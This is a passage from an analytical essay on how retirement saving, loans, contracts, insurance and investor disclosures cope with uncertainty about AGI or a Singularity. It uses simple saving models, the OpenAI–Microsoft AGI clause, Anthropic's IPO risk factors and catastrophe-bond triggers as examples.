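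In *Ghosts in the Code, Shadows in the Ice*, Ali (2026) imagines retirement in 2045, with robot carers that learn from one another and pensions that pay for moving away from a hotter equator. He argues that actuaries will have to check whether the range of possible assets covers the range of possible liabilities, especially in extreme cases, rather than whether assets cover average liabilities. The fund that set aside £831 failed this test. Ali also thinks that ready access to money could be retirees' most pressing concern, so they might hold more in deposits and accept lower returns. He offers a scenario, not a forecast, and in it pension funds, insurers and accounting standards survive and savings still work.

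### When the payments do not stop

So far the Singularity has made every later payment worthless, which is an assumption and not part of the hazard calculation. Suppose instead that £1 paid after the Singularity is worth k times as much to its owner as £1 paid in an ordinary future on the same date. Under the constant hazard with a mean of fifteen years, the contract is worth

831 + 722.5 × k

If k is 0, the contract is worth £831, as before. If k is 1, it is worth £1,554, and the Singularity's arrival date does not affect its value. If k is 2, it is worth £2,276, and an earlier Singularity increases its value.

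Nobody knows k, and an average may be misleading here too. An average of 1 could mean that k is certain to be 1, or that it is equally likely to be 0 or 2, in which case the holder has a 50% chance of getting nothing. Disagreements about retirement saving are largely about k, even when they appear to be about dates.

### Musk's advice and the replies

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said on a podcast in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because "it won't matter". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that he expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 and humanoid robots eventually to outnumber people. He predicts that everyone will then have enough income to buy whatever they want, and better medical care than anyone can get today. In effect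 he sets k at zero, because an extra £100 has no value to someone who can already have anything.

Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?* (2026) reports that he has since repeated the claim, writing on X on 29 October that saving for the distant future was "pointless". On the podcast, he had said that saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". That condition is too broad. IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* notes that his recent five-year estimate was for when AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence, not for when people could stop saving. That prediction could come true in 2031 and a retired teacher could still owe rent in 2046.

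Several people who replied to Musk asked who would pay the rent. Shamubeel Eaqub, chief economist at the New Zealand firm Simplicity, said in RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026) that creating wealth is different from distributing it, and that no mechanism exists to make everyone equally well off. Rupert Carlyon, founder of the investment firm Koura, which gains when people save, added that somebody has to fund a basic income and that the wealthy have shown no desire to pay higher taxes for one.

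Musk's proposal supports their point. In April, according to Mint, he called for the US government to send out cheques for a "universal high income". Retirees who relied on those cheques would depend on a vote in Congress as well as on advances in robotics. Fortune (2026) reports that a British minister has said his government is considering a basic income for workers in areas with high exposure to AI. It also reports that economists doubt such changes will come as fast or as widely as Musk expects. Geoffrey Sanzenbacher, of Boston College's retirement research centre, called Musk's advice especially dangerous because the US state pension faces a shortfall and probable cuts, according to a summary of Business Insider's *Elon Musk said retirement savings 'won't matter' in 20 years*.

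*AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement*, a column in The Straits Times, tries to answer Musk for every kind of future and finds him right only if AI kills everybody. If AI resembled railways and electricity, which transformed daily life while growth averaged just under 2 per cent a year from 1850 to 1929, investments would do well, but not well enough to make up for people's failure to save. If AI sped up invention itself, people would live longer and have more years to pay for. If AI disappointed, markets would fall and the need for savings would be obvious.

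That list omits the future Musk expects, in which machines provide care so cheaply that nobody needs savings to buy it. The column's only response is to doubt that the best robot nurse could replace human company. That may be true, and it would strengthen the case for saving, because human care would be among the few things that abundance didn't make cheap.

Much of the money people save is for needs that may arise before the 2040s. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55 per cent of American adults had set aside three months' expenses for emergencies. Even someone who believes everything Musk predicts could lose her job next year and need those savings.

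### Saving in proportion to the odds

A simple compromise between saving as usual and not saving at all is for the saver to estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time she retires, and save that percentage of the normal amount. At a 60 per cent chance, she would save £600 for every £1,000 normally recommended. The reasoning is that after transformative AI people will be either dead or very rich, so savings matter only if it hasn't arrived. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon, or whose employers match their contributions, would have reason to save more than this.

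The rule is easy to test in a model with two equal periods, work and retirement. A worker earns 1, saves s and spends 1 − s. There is no interest, and the savings are useful in retirement with probability p. She chooses s to make

u(1 − s) + p × u(s)

as large as possible. How cautious she should be depends on θ, her risk aversion, which measures how fast an extra pound loses value as she spends more. If her spending doubles, the value of the next pound falls to a half when θ is 1 and to a quarter when θ is 2. At the best choice, moving a penny between the two periods makes no difference, so

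(1 − s)^(−θ) = p × s^(−θ)

and therefore

s / (1 − s) = p^(1/θ)

If savings are certain to be useful, p is 1 and she saves half her income, which is the normal amount in this model. The table gives the best amount to save as a percentage of normal.

| Chance that savings are useful | Proportional rule | Best saving if θ = 1 | Best saving if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
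| 20% | 20% | 33% | 62% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 48% |

The proportional rule leads to too little saving in every row of the table. For example, if θ is 1 and a worker has an even chance of needing her savings, the rule has her save 0.25 of her income and spend 0.75. Another pound spent now is worth 1/0.75, or 1.33. Another pound saved is worth 1/0.25, or 4, but only if she needs it, so it is worth 2 on average. She should save more until the two values are equal, which happens when she saves a third of her income. The rule accounts for how likely she is to need the money, but not for how badly she will need it if she has cut her savings in half. At an even chance, the rule would be right only for someone with a θ of about 0.63, who minds poverty much less than the people in the table.

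One reply in Annapurna's (2026) LessWrong thread, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, made a similar point without the algebra. Someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20 per cent, because in that case a whole life lies ahead. If savings would be useful in exactly that 20 per cent, the model gives a saving rate of between a third and three-fifths of normal.

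The model leaves out other income, which makes a large difference. Suppose a state pension will pay the worker a fifth of her present income whatever she saves. Normal saving falls to 40 per cent of income. At an even chance and a θ of 1, the best saving is 20 per cent of income, half the normal amount, as the proportional rule recommends. With a θ of 2, the best saving is still 74 per cent of the normal amount. So the rule works better for people with a secure pension, and Sanzenbacher's warning about cuts is a reason for Americans not to rely on it.

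Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has gone much further than the rule recommends. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares still has the retirement account he opened at Google but stopped paying into it about ten years ago. Soares thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that humanity does not have another decade. If the chance were exactly 50 per cent and the hazard constant, humanity would have a 25 per cent chance of surviving twenty years. For someone who will retire in twenty years and has no other provision, the model's recommended saving is 40 per cent of the normal amount at a θ of 1 and 67 per cent at a θ of 2.

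That doesn't prove Soares wrong on his own odds, because he already has some savings. At a θ of 1, it is best to save nothing more once existing provision would replace a quarter of present income, and at a θ of 2, once it would replace half. But somebody who had no savings a decade ago and decided then against saving £5,000 a year would now be about £63,000 poorer, assuming a return of 5 per cent.

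Young savers can change their minds as evidence comes in, but catching up is expensive. At 5 per cent a year, £1,000 saved at 30 grows to about £5,500 by 65. A person who doesn't save that £1,000 and reconsiders at 45 has to save about £2,080 to reach the same sum.

### If capital matters more

Musk assumes that people will need no income from property, but others expect it to be the only income most people have. When a company can rent computing power to keep its accounts, it no longer has to hire an accountant, and her former wage goes to whoever owns the computers. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay widely discussed on LessWrong, states this conclusion in its title. Capital here means machines, buildings, software and the money that buys them.

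Trammell and Ho (2026) write in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that if AGI takes many people's jobs, those with little saved during the transition could be unable to support themselves afterwards. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to keep increasing inequality until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control "all the galaxies".

In the two-period model, the possibility of very large returns, even a thousandfold, is a weak reason to save more. When θ is 1, the size of the return does not affect the best level of saving, because each saved pound buys more but the saver needs each one less. When θ is 2, an outcome in which savings grow a hundredfold is weighted at only a hundredth of its probability, because a small pot would have been enough.

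Lost wages are a much better reason to save more. Suppose a woman of 40 plans to work until 65 and then spend £20,000 a year until 85. Ignoring interest, she needs £400,000, or £16,000 a year for 25 years. If AI ends her career at 50, she needs £700,000, or £70,000 a year for ten years. Few people could save that much, so if capital does become decisive, most workers can't solve the problem by saving. Trammell and Ho therefore compare ways to redistribute the gains.

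People may also save to get ahead of one another. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that face some chance of transformative AI in every period. When it arrives, each household receives a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth relative to everyone else's. An extra pound saved beforehand permanently increases a household's share, so each has a reason to save more than the others. But all the households start with equal wealth and the same beliefs, so they save equal amounts and none gets a larger share. In a discussion of the model, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, its author accepts that the extra saving reduces spending in the short term, but says it isn't wasted even if the technology never comes, because the additional capital eventually raises everyone's spending above what it would have been.

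All this assumes that people who own capital before the singularity will still own it afterwards. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* uses the French Revolution to question that assumption. Revolutionaries took noble property by force, but a few owners with better lawyers, or better AI, might take everyone else's through complicated laws and financial loopholes. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour would also have less reason to protect them. A schoolteacher's pension pot could therefore become worthless even if owning capital became decisive.

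### Four outcomes for a saved pound

The disagreement is easier to handle if the saver works out what one more saved pound would do for her in each possible outcome.

| Outcome | What happens to savings | Worth of an extra saved pound |
|---|---|---|
| No Singularity before or during retirement | They pay for food, rent and care, as now | The ordinary amount |
| Abundance for everyone | People get what they need without them | Almost nothing, except for things that stay scarce |
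| Capital is decisive | Wages disappear and people live on what they own | A great deal to those with little, less to those whose investments have multiplied, nothing to those who lose their property |
| Catastrophe | Nobody is left to spend them | Nothing |

Suppose a saver gives no Singularity a 40 per cent chance and each of the other outcomes 20 per cent. If she counts only the future without a Singularity, she should save 40 per cent of the normal amount under the proportional rule. But her savings are also useful if capital is decisive and she keeps them, so p, the chance that they are useful, is 60 per cent. Under the model, she should then save 75 per cent of normal at a θ of 1. At a θ of 2, she should save 79 per cent if her investments grow tenfold in the outcome where capital is decisive, and 87 per cent if they don't grow at all.

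She would save the same amount if she moved the whole 20 per cent from catastrophe to abundance. This is how Musk and Soares arrive at the same behaviour from nearly opposite forecasts. How much to save depends on how likely it is that both are wrong, not on which of them is closer to the truth.

The two forecasts do differ on what to do with the money. A family that wants to see Italy should go this summer if catastrophe is coming. If abundance is coming instead, the trip will be cheaper and easier in fifteen years, although the grandparents may not be there to share it. Another reply in Annapurna's thread said that hurrying through a list of lifetime ambitions makes sense only if superintelligence is going to make one of them impossible.

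### Long loans

A person who expects money to become useless might borrow as well as spend her savings, since borrowing costs her nothing if the debt never falls due.

*On Uncertain Lifetimes* describes a loan that is cancelled if the borrower dies before repaying it. With interest rates at zero, a borrower who receives $1 owes 1/(1 − p) dollars if she survives, where p is her chance of dying first. At a 20 per cent chance she owes $1.25, so the lender gets back $1 on average. A fair loan that lapsed at the Singularity would carry the same kind of surcharge. Ordinary loans contain no clause cancelling them at the Singularity. A borrower who takes one at the ordinary rate and expects the Singularity to cancel it anyway is betting that the Singularity will come.

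The bet can be a bad one even if it looks good on average. If she sees a 20 per cent chance that she won't have to repay, each £1 borrowed without interest costs her 80p on average. But she has to repay in the same futures where she still has to buy food, and repaying leaves her less money for it. Her worst case is a future in which people's living standards depend on the capital they own, after she has lost her wages, while the courts still enforce debts and she owes more than she owns.

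Most long loans also require repayments from the start. On a mortgage of £200,000 over thirty years at 5 per cent, repaid yearly, the borrower pays about £13,000 a year. After ten years she has paid £130,000 and still owes £162,000. If the Singularity then stops courts from enforcing the debt, it may also stop them from protecting her ownership of the house.

Lenders have the opposite problem. A lender that needs a 5 per cent return and sees a constant 2 per cent risk each year that repayments will stop should charge about 7 per cent. If it instead assumes that repayments will stop on a fixed date in year 15, it will add nothing to the interest rate on a ten-year loan. But if the risk is constant and the average time until repayments stop is fifteen years, the lender has a 49 per cent chance of losing some of the repayments on that loan.

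When a predicted date slips, the delay is most expensive for borrowers who pay nothing until the end of the loan. Suppose a man borrows £20,000 for five years at 10 per cent annual compound interest, with nothing due until the last day, because he is sure the Singularity will come first. When it doesn't, he owes about £32,200. If the lender extends the loan on the same terms for another five years, he will owe about £51,900. His forecast may have been wrong by only a decade, and forecasters disagree by more than that, but he still has to repay the loan on the date in the contract.

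## The objection that the notion is too vague for finance

A lender can put a repayment date in a contract, but putting the Singularity in one is much harder. Suppose an insurer sold a policy that paid £1 million "when the Singularity occurs". A sceptic would say that neither side knew what it had agreed to. To price, insure or contract on an event, people need four things:

1. an event that they can observe, so that everyone can tell whether it has happened
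2. probabilities for when it will happen
3. a payoff in each outcome, in money whose use they can judge
4. somebody able to settle the contract and pay

An insurance policy on a cargo ship meets four conditions: everyone can tell whether the ship has sunk, insurers know how often similar ships sink, the policy states the sum to be paid, and the insurer, the bank and the courts can still operate after the sinking.

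The Singularity seems to lack all of them. The word has at least nine meanings, and even once one is chosen, Sandberg points out that a singularity might be local or global, and might happen at the speed of computers or of history. If a laboratory built a superintelligence in 2031 and the world economy changed in 2041, the policyholder and the insurer could name dates ten years apart without either misreading the policy. Nobody has a record of past singularities from which to calculate the odds. The £1 million might be vital, unnecessary or useless when it arrived, and the insurer might no longer exist.

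Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. The insurer could promise to pay when a computer passes a particular exam. Anyone could check that, but the result might not affect the livelihood the policyholder wanted to insure. A policy against a complete collapse of the economy would cover what she feared, but the insurer would collapse too and be unable to pay her.

### Vagueness, risk and unknown odds

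Only part of this objection is about vagueness. A question is vague if knowing every relevant fact would not settle it. If a contract pays when a town becomes "prosperous", the two sides could read every payslip in the town and still disagree about whether it has. They could fix this by defining the word, for example as a median household income above £50,000 in an official survey.

With risk, the event is clear and the odds are known. A roulette wheel with 37 pockets will stop at a given number once in 37 spins on average. A more precise definition of the event wouldn't help the casino, which only needs to price its bets suitably and keep enough money in reserve to cover a night of heavy losses.

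The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), reserved "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can work out the odds, either by reasoning or from past cases. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. A better definition of the singularity doesn't remove it. People can only work with a range of odds and look for decisions that would be acceptable across the whole range.

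Unknown odds can stop people from betting on an event without stopping them from insuring against it. Suppose a policy pays £1 million if a named AI system causes more than £1 billion of damage this year, as measured by a named auditor. The event is clearly defined, but the insurer can only put its chance between 0.1 and 2 per cent, which makes the average payout between £1,000 and £20,000. A cautious insurer will charge at least £20,000. A company that would suffer the loss might pay that, because it also has to guard against the 2 per cent case. Two equally cautious speculators with nothing at stake would not trade, since each would buy the policy only for less than £1,000 and sell it only for more than £20,000.

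A plan that mentions the Singularity can have all of these problems, but they are easy to confuse. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreement over when the automated coder will arrive is about the odds, so more careful wording would not resolve it.

### Hanson's complaint

The complaint that the concept is vague goes back to the 1998 debate. Vinge fell back on his milder claim, that progress would become harder to understand, and added that this left entirely open what the world would look like afterwards.

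Hanson gave up on 16 September, writing that he had tried to focus the discussion by building it around Vinge's concept, but that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson thought Vinge had left his dramatic opinions about timing and speed out of the concept and was unwilling to defend them. Hanson made the same complaint about Eric Drexler, who had written a great deal about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had not publicly defended his private opinions about its timing.

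Vinge's restrained claim, that progress would become qualitatively less understandable, is easier to defend, but a pension fund couldn't use it because no auditor could certify that this had happened. A fund could instead try to estimate when superhuman intelligence will exist or how fast the economy will change.

Michael Lorrey, another member of the mailing list, replied to Hanson the same day with a definition that would be even harder to put in a contract. He thought of the singularity as a horizon that recedes as people become more intelligent, so nobody ever reaches it. He added that to people with much less technology, his own society was already past it. On this definition, a bond that matured at the singularity would never pay its holder, although people with less technology might think it had matured long ago.

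The word "singularity" may also discourage planning. The Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement*, written after a 2009 workshop on AGI, objects that the word suggests an event horizon, when some features of the near future are already visible and what people do now will matter a great deal. It recommends "early retirement" instead, a phrase suggested by Chris Peterson. The new phrase is no more precise, but it describes what people have to prepare for, a life without wages.

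The same essay includes a hypothetical price forecast, which is more useful to a contract than either name. Under that forecast, an AI able to do a person's work might cost a million dollars in 2020, a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040, give or take a decade. The price would fall a thousandfold every ten years, or roughly by half every year. The forecast may be wrong, but two people could specify a job, check the price of having a machine do it each year, and settle a bet on that price without mentioning the singularity.

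### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft used such an event in a contract. For years, their agreement included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through its revisions.

| Date | What the companies said or reportedly agreed about AGI | Who would decide |
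|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work; Microsoft becomes the preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technology | Not stated in the announcement |
| 2023 | AGI is a system able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | Not stated in the reports |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and others check the declaration; Microsoft's rights to research methods end then or after 2030, whichever is sooner | An independent expert panel |
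| February 2026 | Definition and process unchanged | The same panel |
| April 2026 | Payments to Microsoft run through 2030 and its licence through 2032, whatever OpenAI's technology can do | Nobody needs to |

The charter's definition is hard to measure because it does not specify what to count when deciding what makes up "most economically valuable work". A machine might outperform people at work that earns 60 per cent of all wages but makes up only 40 per cent of all jobs. It would then meet the definition if the measure is wages, but not if it is jobs.

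The $100 billion test replaced a claim about ability with a sum of money. Accountants can measure profits, but the test depended on whether a system was able to generate them, so somebody would still have had to judge a forecast. Profit also doesn't measure intelligence. A chatbot could earn $100 billion from advertising without being able to run a shop, and a superintelligence would earn nothing if its owners gave it away.

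The expert panel replaced the definition with a procedure. Many contracts work this way, such as a building contract that lets an architect decide whether a house is finished. The parties don't need a perfect definition if they agree to accept someone's decision. But the panel would only check a declaration that OpenAI had chosen to make, and that declaration could end some of Microsoft's rights. The panel could correct a premature declaration, but it could not act if OpenAI never made one.

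In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention the AGI clause, but Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean the clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports it is gone.

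A simple case shows why a fixed date can suit both sides. Suppose a firm owes a licence fee of £100 million a year for five years, but the fee stops if AGI arrives first. The firm puts the hazard of AGI at 20 per cent a year and the licensor puts it at 5 per cent. Ignoring interest, the firm expects to pay

100 × (1 − e^(−0.2 × 5)) / 0.2 = £316 million

and the licensor, using 0.05 in place of 0.2, expects to receive £442 million. They disagree by £126 million before they have begun to argue about what AGI means. If the fee runs for five years regardless, both know that it comes to £500 million, and they can bargain over that.

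This history supports the objection. Microsoft and OpenAI had excellent lawyers and knew the technology unusually well, but after trying a definition, a profit figure and a panel, they chose calendar dates. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same amendment ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and let OpenAI sell through other cloud providers. The companies may have given up the clause as part of that bargain rather than because it was unworkable.

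### What AI companies tell investors

OpenAI also advised investors, in the operating agreement of the subsidiary that took their money, to think of an investment as something like a donation, because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning includes no odds and no test for AGI, and investors have to guess what a dollar will be worth afterwards.

Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors the maximum return their contract allows, and sends them away. Soon nobody needs anything and capitalism ends. The event was clear and OpenAI paid in full, so the contract worked, but the investors have nothing left to use the money for.

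Investors have kept buying anyway. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. According to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*, a document for prospective investors in OpenAI's recent record round listed more familiar risks, including dependence on Microsoft, a shortage of chips and a regional conflict that affected its Taiwanese chip supplier. The draft prospectus OpenAI has filed for a public share offering remains confidential, and Sam Altman has said the company will not go public in 2026.

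Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It has 335 pages, of which 93 list risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's list of risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's list at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

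The risks listed in Anthropic's IPO filing include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and something close to Good's intelligence explosion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* explains that Anthropic uses its models to help produce later ones, and that the company warns a flaw could pass unnoticed from one generation to the next. Anthropic also warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to test and safeguard them.

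But a risk factor doesn't have to be measurable. Companies list what could go wrong partly so that shareholders can't later claim that nobody warned them, and they don't have to give a date or a probability. Investors have to look elsewhere for a probability. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. If a share would be worth nothing in that case and $100 otherwise, his range reduces its expected value to between $75 and $90.

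Investors can make some decisions without knowing the probability of extinction. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if AI kills everybody, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Suppose a share is worth $120 and a bond $100 if humanity survives. A 10 per cent chance of extinction reduces these values to $108 and $90, and a 25 per cent chance reduces them to $90 and $75. The share is worth 1.2 times as much as the bond in every case, so somebody choosing between them can ignore the risk of extinction, though it still matters to somebody choosing between investing and spending. A smaller disaster would affect the choice between shares and bonds, because a company in trouble has to pay its bondholders before its shareholders.

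Anthropic has also made large commitments without waiting for a definition of the singularity. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Those contracts can specify prices, quantities and dates without defining the singularity, though they may still turn out badly if the world changes before they end.

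On the day it filed, Anthropic (2026) said it had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price. Investors later placed orders for about six times as many shares as were available, according to reports cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

### Insurers and the meaning of AI

An insurer needs a definition of the disaster to know which claims to pay, although a shareholder can buy shares without one. Bloomberg Law reports that the insurance industry has no standard definition even of AI. One policy form describes a system that uses "human-defined objectives" to make predictions or decisions, while another covers systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy. A machine that had begun to set its own goals might fit the second description but not the first.

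Other policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. That makes the insured system easy to identify, but if the model designed its own successor, the successor might not be covered. Many insurers prefer not to cover generative AI, and by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for it in general liability policies across 49 American states.

Even with a perfect definition, insurers would still need the expertise to estimate the odds and the capacity to pay. In its prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic incident, the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to provide enough cover. Cover is also short for smaller losses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, OpenAI has about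 $300 million of cover for new AI risks and faces lawsuits that could cost billions.

National Law Review compares this with the early years of insurance against computer crime. Old policies covered such losses without mentioning them, insurers then excluded them, and eventually a separate market developed to cover them. The comparison is encouraging for ordinary AI accidents, because insurers can learn from each year's claims, but less so for a singularity, which might produce no claims for years and then more than anyone could pay. Bloomberg Law makes a similar distinction, accepting that civilisation-scale harm could make insurance irrelevant but expecting most AI accidents to be severe without being catastrophic.

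### Exams, income shares and growth rates

Forecasting sites face a milder version of the insurer's problem, since they have to score every forecast. The question behind the Metaculus median of 2033 requires a single AI system to pass four tests. It must pass for a human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, assemble a detailed model car, answer questions across dozens of subjects with high accuracy, and solve most of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle the question. Otherwise, the question's author and two experts can vote.

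These resolution criteria remove most of the vagueness, but they leave out the economy. A system that had replaced half the world's accountants would not count if it couldn't assemble the model car, while one that passed every test might be too expensive for anyone to use. A pension fund that adopted the 2033 median would be planning for an advance in robot dexterity as much as for a change in what its assets will earn.

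Criteria can also go out of date. One of the tests in Metaculus's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, refers to the standard for the Loebner silver prize, an award in an annual conversation contest that no longer takes place. People who write long financial contracts try to plan for this by naming a substitute in case an index disappears.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for signs that fast progress in computing could come to dominate the growth of the whole economy. That depends on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper. If the price halves and they buy three times as much, their spending on it rises by half, and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, their spending falls by a quarter, and computing becomes a smaller part of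 the economy even as it improves.

These shares matter because each sector contributes to growth roughly in proportion to its size. If productivity in computing rises by 50 per cent a year, computing adds about 2 percentage points to growth when it is 4 per cent of the economy, and about 25 when it is half. Nordhaus therefore tested, among other things, whether information goods were taking a rising share of spending, whether capital was taking a rising share of income, and whether productivity growth was speeding up. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

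His data predate the recent growth of AI, so the conclusion may be out of date, but anyone can repeat the tests. Government statisticians supply the figures and don't have to decide what intelligence is. However, the tests measure an approaching change in growth, so they would miss a superintelligence that nobody had yet put to work. A contract would also need a rule for combining the results, since two tests might come out positive and five negative.

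Defining the singularity by a growth threshold gives a single answer to whether it has happened. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses a threshold of more than 30 per cent annual growth in world output. At 30 per cent, output doubles about every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3 per cent.

The growth figure has to be for the whole world, because single countries sometimes pass the threshold for ordinary reasons. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 per cent in 2022 after it began to produce oil. World growth could also pass the threshold during recovery from a disaster. If a war halved output and reconstruction then raised it by 30 per cent, output would still be 35 per cent lower than before the war. A contract could exclude this case by also requiring output to exceed its previous peak.

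Statisticians would have more trouble measuring growth, because they have to separate changes in quantity from changes in price, which is hardest when products are new or nearly free. If AI gave everybody an excellent doctor for free, spending on doctors would fall, and the growth figures might show little of the benefit. The figures would also arrive after the economy had already been growing at the new rate for months. If the first sign of superintelligence were a catastrophe, output would never pass the threshold.

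### Paying the winner in advance

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, because nobody would be left to pay him if AI killed everybody. If AI has not ended the world by that date, Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

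The bet is also a loan. Doubling $100 in thirteen years takes a return of about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at a rate r above inflation, he breaks even when the chance p that AI ends the world in time satisfies

(1 − p) × 200 = 100 × (1 + r)^13

At an interest rate of zero, p is 50 per cent. At 2 per cent, p is about 35 per cent, and at 5.5 per cent it is close to zero, because the terms are then no worse than those of an ordinary loan. Inferring Yudkowsky's beliefs from the bet requires knowing how much he valued having the money early.

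Caplan has already paid, so he carries the risk that Yudkowsky will be unable or unwilling to repay him in 2030. That risk hardly matters for $200 between two people with reputations to protect. A pension fund making the same bet for £200 million would ask for security, and the other side would have to lock away assets it had hoped to spend. Locking up the whole sum would defeat the purpose of being paid early.

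The bet works partly because it covers only one outcome, human extinction through AI, which the two men defined by a condition that any survivor could check. Yudkowsky still owes the money if machines take over all paid work or a few owners take over all property, as long as people are alive. Paying in advance solves the problem of collecting after a catastrophe and gives the recipient a reason to spend the money now, but it doesn't protect anyone from the catastrophe.

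### Triggers in place of the event

When an event is hard to define, financial contracts often pay on something easier to measure. The best-known example is a catastrophe bond. Investors put up money, which a trustee holds in safe assets, and receive interest. If a specified disaster occurs, the money goes to the insurer or government that issued the bond; otherwise the investors get it back. The payer's solvency matters much less than usual because the trustee already holds the money.

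Jamaica has a $150 million catastrophe bond of this kind. It pays according to a storm's central air pressure as the storm crosses particular areas on a map, so no one has to decide whether a hurricane has been "devastating". Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in July 2024, but the bond paid nothing because the storm's pressure was not low enough in the specified areas. Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 was much stronger, and Jamaica received the full amount.

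A similar contract could help an accountant who fears that AI will take her work. It might pay if the official number of employed accountants fell by 30 per cent within three years. She would not have to prove that AI caused the fall, and the payment would not depend on whether anybody called the change a singularity. The statistics office would publish the figure, and a trustee would already hold the money.

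This answers the charge of vagueness, but it introduces what insurers call basis risk, the chance that the trigger and the loss don't coincide. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI ruins her career. The trigger would catch 80 per cent of those cases, but it would also fire in 5 per cent of the cases in which her career survived. The chance of a payment is then

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

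The buyer pays for a 12.5 per cent chance of a payout to cover a 10 per cent chance of a loss, and if the loss occurs, she still has a 20 per cent chance of receiving nothing. A more specific trigger might reduce payouts made when there is no loss, but could also miss more real losses.

People who rely on triggers also concede much of the sceptic's point, that nobody can insure against the Singularity as such. Triggers offer protection only against particular consequences that somebody thought of in advance. Defining a trigger also doesn't establish how likely it is to be met. People who price hurricane bonds have more than a century of storm records, but there are no comparable records for superintelligence. Investors might still buy such bonds if the interest was high enough to allow for bad guesses.

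Even if the contract is clear about when it pays, the collateral may lose its value for the same reason that the accountant loses her job. A hurricane in Jamaica has almost no effect on US Treasury bills, so the money is safe when the island needs it. But a change large enough to put a third of all accountants out of work could also alter interest rates, tax revenues and the government's ability to repay its debts.

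## What asset prices and interest rates can say

Investors who expect AI to change interest rates have a reason to act before it happens. Anyone who buys a thirty-year government bond, for example, has to consider what a pound will be worth to them in thirty years. Economists have therefore tried to infer what investors believe about AI from the prices of bonds and shares.

Economists start by replacing the word "singularity" with quantities that fit in an equation. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe the singularity as a state in which the world economy no longer needs human input. Today a firm that buys more computers still needs people to work with them. Once machines could do every task, the firm could add computers alone, and output could grow about as fast as computing power, a rate they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year. They assume that energy shortages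 won't prevent this. Their scenarios also include a chance of human extinction, and other economists add the share of income that would pass from workers to the owners of machines.

### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

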